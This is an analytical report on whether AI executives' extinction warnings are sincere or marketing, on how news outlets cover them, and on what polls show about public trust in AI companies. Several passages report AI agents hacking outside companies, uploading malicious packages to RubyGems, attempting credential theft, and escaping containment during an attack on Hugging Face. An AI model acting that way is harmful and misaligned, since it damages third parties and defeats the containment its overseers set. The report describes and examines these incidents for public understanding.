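The fear that AI could cause human extinction is older than these companies. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the "corporate PR stunt" theory was "demonstrably false", because researchers had voiced these concerns for decades. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls spending months with people who held these fears in San Francisco, London and Oxford just over a decade ago. He found the fears unconvincing, so he has no obvious reason to defend the sincerity of the people who held them.

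Krueger's history shows that the companies didn't invent the danger, but they could still be using an existing fear to sell their products. Sam Altman's 2015 blog post appeared almost a year before OpenAI was formally founded, but he was already helping to set up the company when he made his remark about the end of the world that June.

A company that wanted to advertise danger should be eager to publicise its models' misbehaviour. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had hacked outside companies, but OpenAI has been less forthcoming, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry, and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hit the site but called their actions "benign". That answer is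 inconsistent with a wish to make the agents sound frightening, though fear of lawsuits could explain it.

### Warnings and share offerings

The timing of the 2026 warnings looks worse for the companies. In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had filed a preliminary application for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Around the same time, both sharpened their warnings about self-improving AI, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said their talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address a public backlash.

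Marcus suspects the companies want to look responsible, while Vinsel, who sees the warnings as advertising, thinks they want to look powerful. In *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, Ian Bremmer's outlet GZERO Media combines both motives with a third, though it grants that some of the concern is legitimate. It argues that the companies gain from excitement before an offering, and that they may also welcome a slower pace because they are struggling to finance and build enough data centres. If so, even a real slowdown would hurt them less than it seems.

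Marketing is a plausible motive for the warnings, but it fits the longer record less well. Obsolete describes Altman and Dario Amodei sounding more cheerful as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and the only drawback he specified in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how good a world with AI could be, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely suspected that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators had made both men less willing to talk about catastrophe.

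Some observers think commercial pressure makes leaders hide the danger, and others think it makes them exaggerate it. Both could be true in different years, since a company may want to reassure customers in one and impress investors in another. But if both optimism and alarm count as marketing, the timing of a statement isn't enough to test whether it was marketing. The companies also had a reason besides marketing to speak in 2026, because AI was doing more of the work of building AI.

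In September the two companies' plans diverged. Altman told Fortune that it was an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO and that OpenAI would not list that year, citing safety. Anthropic continued with its IPO plans, Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reported on 14 September. OpenAI's delay makes it less likely that its warnings were meant to promote an offering, though Altman may also have had financial reasons for waiting. Anthropic's case is more suspicious, but the company doesn't look desperate for cash. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that it had just had its second consecutive profitable quarter, with revenue above $11.5 billion.

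### What the September share prices show

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development, AI stocks fell. According to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%. The Los Angeles Times reported that SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, fell 11%. If the warnings were meant to excite investors, they appear to have failed.

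However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Amodei's essay made a claim and a proposal that should affect prices differently. The claim that AI is becoming dangerously powerful might make investors want more of it, while the proposal to slow down implies that developers will buy fewer chips. Nvidia's fall fits the second effect, but a one-day price change can't separate the two. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose on the same day, as investors began to favour companies that could profit by cutting their spending on AI.

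Investors also had other news to consider. Mint's *US market crash* noted that they expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, which can depress technology shares. SoftBank's fall followed both the warnings and Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's offering. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so nobody could see directly how investors thought the essay had affected their value. The episode shows that calling for a slowdown can hurt a company's suppliers and backers, but it provides little evidence of whether the leaders expected to gain.

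### Do warnings bring rules that protect large companies?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the second charge in October 2025. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups.

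Safety rules can favor large companies over small ones. A rule that requires a team of lawyers and testers might cost a company with billions in revenue very little but ruin a company with ten employees. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had become big enough to encourage regulation and control what it looked like, which could prevent competition.

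Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rebutted the attack and that Hoffman, an investor, defended the company. The content of the rules matters more than these replies. If Sacks is right, we would expect the companies that warn most to support laws whose costs fall mainly on smaller rivals.

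California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and the governor signed about two weeks before Sacks made his accusation, does not fit that accusation well. Its computing and revenue thresholds put the heavier duties on Anthropic and spare most start-ups. Sacks could still object that small companies would struggle to follow many different state laws, but that would not show that Anthropic designed this one to hurt competitors.

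The large companies have generally not welcomed regulation, as the opposition to SB 1047 showed. Lovely retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg reportedly didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by pushing into AI. He apparently saw talk of danger as a threat to his business.

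The capture argument is stronger against some other proposals. A reader's comment on Lovely's article quotes a paper on open-source AI, *Open (For Business)*, which points out that OpenAI argued against openly releasing models above a certain capability. A rule against such releases would protect companies that sell access to closed models from competitors that give theirs away. Amodei's proposed limits on the pace of development could likewise preserve the lead of companies that were ahead when the limits began. Both points are reasons for lawmakers to ask whom a rule would burden and to let people other than the leading developers draft it, but neither shows that the danger is imaginary.

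### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Natasha Lennard's version of the third claim doesn't require knowing what executives believe. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing known harms. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, has similarly told people to look at present-day job losses, surveillance and concentrated power.

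This partly conflicts with Sacks's charge. He complains that the warnings bring too much regulation, while Lennard fears they help companies avoid scrutiny. Both could be right only if the warnings encourage rules about future catastrophes while weakening pressure for rules about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

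Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

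The effects of the existential-risk headlines were as follows. The adjusted P values are the better guide to significance because the researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance. By convention, values below 0.05 count as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
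| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
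| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. The only one that fell was the rating of their impact in the second study. It was 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and the larger third study didn't reproduce the drop. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

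These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction crowds out concern about bias or misinformation. They don't test the effect of months of coverage, and the researchers collected their data two years before the warnings of 2026. Lennard's argument is also mainly about companies and politics. A legislature has limited time, and a hearing on superintelligence may replace one on surveillance even if every voter cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, draws the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

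The hacking incidents of 2026 also make present and future harm harder to separate. An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems without being asked has already done damage, and the break-in is also the kind of evidence people cite when they warn about losing control of AI.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

If a critic proved that Amodei's warnings helped Anthropic sell shares, people would have reason to give his word less weight, but that wouldn't show that AI is safe. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) allow that the leaders' reasons may be self-serving and that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

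A leader's motive to warn can make a warning useless as evidence of danger, but the warning is evidence of safety only if the leader would be less likely to give it when the danger was real. For example, if a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a leader with shares to sell would certainly warn about it either way, the warning carries no information and the listener should stay at 10%. Dropping to 2% because the speaker is biased would be a mistake. If instead the leader would warn with 90% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't, the odds go from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the listener should move to about 14%.

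Listeners therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the executives' word. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and in September 2026 he called an estimate of extinction risk above 10% "not unreasonable". Forecasters outside the companies disagree widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a group of nine who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In a study, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38%. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who suspects that some leaders' warnings are partly marketing, thinks the lower figures are probably closer to the truth. The range suggests that most of the disagreement would remain without the commercial motive.

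### What would show that a leader is insincere

The clearest proof of exaggeration would be a private estimate of the risk well below the public one. For example, internal messages might show that a chief executive told colleagues extinction was a fantasy while warning the Senate about it. A communications plan might also show that warnings were scheduled to raise demand for shares.

The little insider testimony that exists suggests that the warnings are sincere. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that they were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers moderated their language for the press but expressed fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). About a year before Lovely's article, an unnamed employee of a major developer, possibly also Anthropic, told him that the founders' concern was usually genuine and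 that hype or regulatory capture didn't motivate them much. Neither account comes with documents that an outsider could check. Still, both people had access that the critics lack, and Coxon was attacking his employer's conduct at the time.

A leader who keeps warning after it has driven away customers or delayed a share sale is also harder to accuse of marketing than one who warns only when it helps the business. If Anthropic's leaders go quiet about risk soon after the company sells shares in its planned listing, with no new evidence that its models are safer, Marcus's suspicion will be much more credible.

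## How do journalists cover what AI leaders say about risk?

People who want evidence that doesn't depend on an executive's word mostly rely on journalists to find it. To measure how well journalists do this, researchers use content analysis, in which they take a sample of news articles and count features such as who speaks in each one, what prompted it and which dangers it describes.

### Who speaks in stories about AI

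*An Industry-Led Debate*, an early study by Brennen and Nielsen published four years before ChatGPT's release, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles focused on companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. Industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, were six times as common as government sources and nearly twice as common as academics. Reporters rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

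The press release also says that a third of the articles were based on industry sources. But Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the same 33% as industry's share of all the sources the team identified. Nielsen helped run the study, so his version is probably right. He also cites similar findings from Canada and a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was favourable to AI and treated it as an economic story.

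The British results show how heavily reporters relied on executives, but in 2018 the executives were mostly promoting AI's usefulness, so the results don't show what reporters do when an executive says the product is dangerous.

Later research on leading newspapers found more caution. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026) coded 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year before generative AI took off. According to its abstract, the newspapers wrote more about everyday uses than about speculative futures, and their tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. That study also found coverage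 more critical than people had assumed.

These findings are compatible with the British ones, because a story can start from a product launch, quote the chief executive first and still be wary in tone. Elite papers also have more specialist reporters than most newsrooms can afford.

The link between tone and sources in the American papers comes closest here to measuring whether reporters challenge executives. It suggests that quoting an outside source changes a story, although reporters may also skip outside sources when the product is trivial. It would be more useful to know what share of executives' claims about risk the reporters checked, and against what. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still little large-scale research on how people discuss AI.

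### How much of the coverage is about catastrophe

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured which dangers reporters write about. They gathered articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. The model identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. Its sorting closely matched the researchers' own on a test sample of 300 harms.

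In the American articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered failures and limitations of AI systems. The last category includes extinction, along with chatbots whose guardrails are easy to break. A story about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen would probably count as malicious use. The study therefore doesn't give a figure for catastrophe as a whole.

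A study by Allaham and colleagues suggests that outlets with different politics mean different things by unsafe AI. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about systems that were not capable or robust enough, while right-leaning ones wrote about systems capable enough to annihilate humankind. However, the researchers illustrate this contrast with examples and don't count how common each type of story was. Right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from collecting most of the articles they had identified, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

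Other studies suggest that only a minority of AI coverage is about catastrophe. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders read Swedish articles and found 11 whose core argument concerned long-term risk and 32 with no core argument about risk. One of the 11 accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

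Even a small share of AI coverage can amount to many stories. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) points out that coverage grew so much after November 2022 that almost any topic related to AI now gets more space than before. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American stories about AI are unusually likely to teach caution, but that much of the difference disappears after adjusting for how negative the stories are. North American news is also more negative on other subjects, so some of the alarm in American headlines may reflect a general habit of negative reporting.

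### Five outlets on the warnings of September 2026

Most of this research predates the warnings of September 2026, but individual stories about them can be compared. The five below differ in date and type. Axios and Semafor published theirs soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. On 14 September, the Associated Press (AP) published an explainer and The Intercept published an opinion column. Newslaundry, an Indian site, published an analysis a week later.

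| Outlet | Main voices | What it compares the warnings with | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Amodei, Altman, Coxon, an international scientific report | Recent hacking by AI agents; the scientific report | Evidence |
| Axios | Coxon, OpenAI and Anthropic staff, two politicians | OpenAI's lobbying on outside audits | Staff fears, then conduct |
| Semafor | Coxon | His account of why the companies race | The companies' motives |
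| The Intercept | The columnist, with executives as her target | Harm that AI already does | The executives' motives |
| Newslaundry | Coxon, four company heads, Geoffrey Hinton | The views of academic researchers | Motive and danger together |

The AP story by Alex Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), appeared in many outlets, including ABC7 Los Angeles and The New Indian Express. Veiga asked how reasonable it was to fear a catastrophe and answered, "No one knows." He then cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. The report found the beginnings of some worrying abilities in today's systems, but not enough for people to lose control of them. Veiga also noted that, according to some observers, people had disabled some of the guardrails before the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents. This gives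 readers a good idea of the evidence, but he left out Anthropic's weakened pause pledge and its planned share sale, so they learn little about whether the company acts as if it believes its own warnings.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* made the most direct comparison between what AI leaders say and what their companies do. It quoted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who said that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He said OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Axios also gave OpenAI's side through Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, who said it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and admitted that it didn't yet have one. The comparison would have been stronger if Axios had described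 what OpenAI asked legislators to change, because readers have only Bores's account of the lobbying.

Chivers (2026) led his Semafor item, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, with Coxon's explanation of Anthropic's behaviour. Coxon said the company believed it was the only responsible developer and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first. This charge concerns a motive other than greed, and it could be true of a company that is completely sincere about the danger.

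Lennard argued in The Intercept that the warnings were a distraction. Her column gives readers reasons to be suspicious of the speakers, but those reasons don't help them judge how likely a catastrophe is.

Writing for Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma took both the leaders' motives and the danger seriously, but they were less careful with the evidence. They inferred a "broad consensus" among academic researchers and industry leaders, although the AP had reported a week earlier that experts had no consensus on how likely a catastrophe was. They also quoted Hinton saying that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate, which fits poorly with a consensus.

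Some reports of the best-known number also contained small errors. Samrat X and Sharma attributed Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 percent" to Coxon, who had said 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) said that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", although the article correctly gave Hubinger's period as the next decade. The change shortens the period from ten years to about four, which makes the claim much more alarming.

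Outlets based outside the West sometimes rely on Western reporting. The New Indian Express printed the AP's story, and Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* drew on the Wall Street Journal for its account of the dangers.

The best check of a specific forecast appeared in another relayed story, Newsbeast's *Μπορεί η AI να γίνει η αιτία της καταστροφής του ανθρώπινου είδους;*, a Greek summary of a Guardian article. It covered Amodei's warning that AI agents could soon take over large parts of the internet. Gary Marcus called the warning exaggerated, citing an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which an advanced Anthropic model could break into only small, poorly protected systems on its own. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, added that the internet isn't a single system and that traffic can be routed around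 trouble. Unlike speculation about his share price, both points bear on whether Amodei is right, but neither refutes him, because he was describing more capable agents six to twelve months later.

### When staff or documents contradict a leader

Journalists can compare an executive's statements with other public material, but the company controls much of what becomes public. Investigative reporters can go further by finding staff who will talk and documents the company didn't intend to publish. Allaham and colleagues credit such reporters with exposing earlier algorithmic harms, including the Dutch child benefits scandal. They also note that journalists, unlike a company's own researchers, are structurally independent.

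Reporters can sometimes check an AI leader's claim without an investigation, by comparing it with the statement it describes. After Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that Anthropic was a "most responsible player". Hindustan Times quotes Amodei saying that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but criticising an industry that was moving too fast. Coxon wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reported that he also accused both of downplaying the power of what they were building. Amodei was right that Coxon objected to the race, but wrong to suggest that he had spared Anthropic.

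Company documents can help journalists check what AI leaders say. In 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo faced this choice. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published details of company documents that contained such provisions and bore Altman's signature. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise.

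The signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the provisions, since executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare. But it made his denial much harder to accept without further explanation, which comparing his public statements could not have done. Although the dispute was about employment terms, it mattered for reporting on AI risk because those terms could have silenced the people best placed to contradict him.

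A leaker chooses which documents to release, and a former employee may have a grievance. The company's reply therefore belongs in the story, provided the reporter also says whether it addresses their evidence.

### Access, money and balance

Critics of AI journalism suspect several pressures of distorting it, and the evidence for them is uneven.

It is plausible but unproven that reporters go easy on AI leaders to keep their access. The British study documents that reporters depend on executives for interviews. News organisations also host the executives they cover, and Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* notes that Amodei gave his 25% estimate at an Axios event. That doesn't show that access softens coverage, and Axios later published the criticism of OpenAI's lobbying.

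Publishers may also have a financial interest in the companies. *Revealed* (2026), a report by the British think tank IPPR, says that AI companies pay for and prioritise some outlets' content while using other outlets' content for free. This is evidence of financial ties but not of slanted reporting. To show a slant, researchers would have to compare a publisher's coverage before and after it signed a licensing deal, and with coverage by similar publishers that had no deal. The direction of any slant is also unclear, because if AI leaders' warnings are a form of marketing, a publisher that wanted to please an AI company might exaggerate the danger.

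Foundations fund some journalism and research about AI, and they may have their own views on which dangers matter. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero* (2025), a study of relations between publishers and technology companies, discloses that the Tow and MacArthur foundations funded it. Readers can use such disclosures to consider the funder's interests, but not to determine whether the money affected the work. The allegation that philanthropic funding has distorted coverage of AI risk remains unproven.

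False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence favours one of them. A journalist would create false balance by treating it as an open question whether AI agents have ever attacked outside systems, because the companies themselves have confirmed such attacks. Veiga's "No one knows" is not an example, because experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

Journalists can also have difficulty finding independent critics. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who calls the extinction arguments "sci-fi" and says they help AI companies recruit. The article discloses that he is also a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. His criticism may be sound, but readers who want a view from outside the industry need another source as well.

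The evidence is better for more ordinary pressures. J. Scott Brennen, who led the British study, said that news organisations had cut specialist science and technology reporting, which leaves fewer people able to question a technical claim. Newsrooms may also favour alarming stories. At the event described in Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025*, Victoria Nash, director of the Oxford Internet Institute, said that negative stories about technology attract the most attention. A newsroom with few specialists could therefore repeat both a company's sales pitch and its most frightening warning without checking them.

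### Reporting one claim well

Researchers have suggested ways to improve this coverage. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019) recommends quoting a wider range of prominent academics on what AI can do and how it might fail, but warns that many academics now have ties to companies. *The Many Morals of AI* suggests that journalists consider whether a story's lesson follows from its evidence or from a habit of telling such stories. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites a warning by Johnson and Verdicchio that people debating AI risk can mistake human decisions for machine autonomy. Nielsen quotes AI researcher Timnit Gebru's complaint that news organisations don't look in their own archives before hyping the technology again.

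In early September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

A reporter should begin with what Pachocki claimed. He was giving his current belief about every developer, including his own. He didn't say that anyone had already lost control of AI, so a headline such as "OpenAI scientist says AI is out of control" would misreport him. He also didn't say that development should stop. "Much longer" could mean months or years, and he would need to explain what degree of alignment he considers sufficient.

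The reporter could then look for evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. The account should include the human decisions involved, such as who designed the test and which safeguards they had switched off. An expert with no financial tie to a developer could say whether the incident supports a claim about all developers or only about OpenAI's precautions.

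The reporter should next check OpenAI's conduct. The company paused parts of its frontier development after the attack, which is consistent with Pachocki's concern. But it released GPT-6 Astra only three days before he published his warning, and Bores says it has fought mandatory audits. The reporter should read the bills and OpenAI's submissions, ask the company to explain them, and search the archive for what Pachocki and Altman said about earlier releases.

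A journalist might write: "OpenAI's chief scientist believes that no AI company can responsibly keep developing its models at full speed for much longer, though he gave no date. His company released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, three days before he wrote this. It had paused some development after its agents attacked another company, but a New York legislator says it has also lobbied against mandatory outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require."

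## What does the public think of AI leaders and their assurances?

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. But 73% worried that those companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

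Polls can measure how many people would believe an AI leader who says a danger is under control. They can't show whether the leader is candid, because respondents know even less about the leader's private beliefs than reporters do.

### Trust in the companies

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten were not confident, and The Next Web (2026) gives the exact share with little or no confidence as 59%. A larger share, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

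Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a yearly survey with Bentley University. In 2026, 27% of Americans said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Trust fell fastest among adults under 30. Among them, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%.

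Both questions cover any business that uses AI, including a bank with a customer service chatbot, and not just frontier developers. The Reuters/Ipsos question is more relevant because it is about AI companies and preventing harm, but a respondent could think that a company takes safety seriously and still worry that it hasn't done enough. The complaint also predates this year's incidents. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in April 2025 that Americans thought businesses were not doing enough about AI.

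AI companies' growing number of users is not evidence of trust. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% said they used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time.

### Trust in named executives

In a poll published in August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). A majority distrusted each of the nine technology leaders in the poll. Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir was the most distrusted, at 81%, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the least, at 65%.

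Young Americans distrusted Dario Amodei more than several of his rivals, although he has warned about AI more consistently than most of them. According to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*, about 76% of the 1,088 people surveyed distrusted him, while around 70% distrusted Jensen Huang, who dismisses the danger. So a reputation for warning did not earn Amodei more trust than Huang had, at least before Amodei's September essay.

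A second poll ranks Amodei quite differently. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline in early May, and Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) published the results. Each executive's rating is the share of voters with a positive view of them minus the share with a negative view.

| Executive | Distrusted to act responsibly on AI, ages 18–34 | Net rating, registered voters |
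|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | about 76% | −33 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 71% | −66 |
| Sam Altman | 69% | −51 |
| Satya Nadella | 65% | −3 |

Amodei is the most distrusted of these four in one poll and the second-best liked in the other. The difference in age may explain part of this, and so may his being less famous. The trust and distrust figures for Nadella in the CNBC poll add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had to choose a side even on people they had never heard of, and people naturally withhold trust from strangers. A net rating, by contrast, counts people with no opinion as zero. Suppose only 40 in every 100 people know of an executive, and 30 of them dislike him while 10 like him, so his net rating is −20. If 50 of the 60 who don't know of him say they don't trust him, along with the 30 who dislike him, his distrust score is 80%. Pew's figures make this plausible for Amodei,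 since 44% of adults had used ChatGPT and only 6% had used Anthropic's Claude.

Veleonis advises companies on public opinion, so it benefits if executives believe they have a trust problem. Its press release calls trust "a deployment constraint for the AI industry". Readers therefore have reason to be cautious about its interpretation and choice of questions, though it published its sample, dates and margin of error, and pollsters without that commercial interest have found similar patterns. When Veleonis asked voters which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure, and Google, the most frequently chosen company, got 10%.

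Amodei has called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". In an August post quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), he wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that go back decades. He doubted that public relations could help and thought that "actually curing cancer" might. The Veleonis poll suggests this explanation is only partly right. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by 20 points on average, but viewed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. If people distrusted the whole industry, the older companies should have done badly too.

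### How many people fear a catastrophe

In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%) or leave people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%).

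The pollsters did not define "high risk" as a probability. One person might call a 2% chance of extinction high because the outcome is so terrible, while another might use the word only for chances above 50%. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for a probability instead, and nobody knows how many of those who answered 10% or more would have ticked "high risk". The figures therefore don't show whether the public is more or less frightened than the people who build AI.

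People seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

### The same public, 39% or 57% negative

Headlines about public opinion on AI often depend on whether respondents had a way to avoid taking sides. Four polls from 2026 asked in different words whether AI is good or bad for society:

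| Pollster | What respondents judged | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Impact on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | about 1% |

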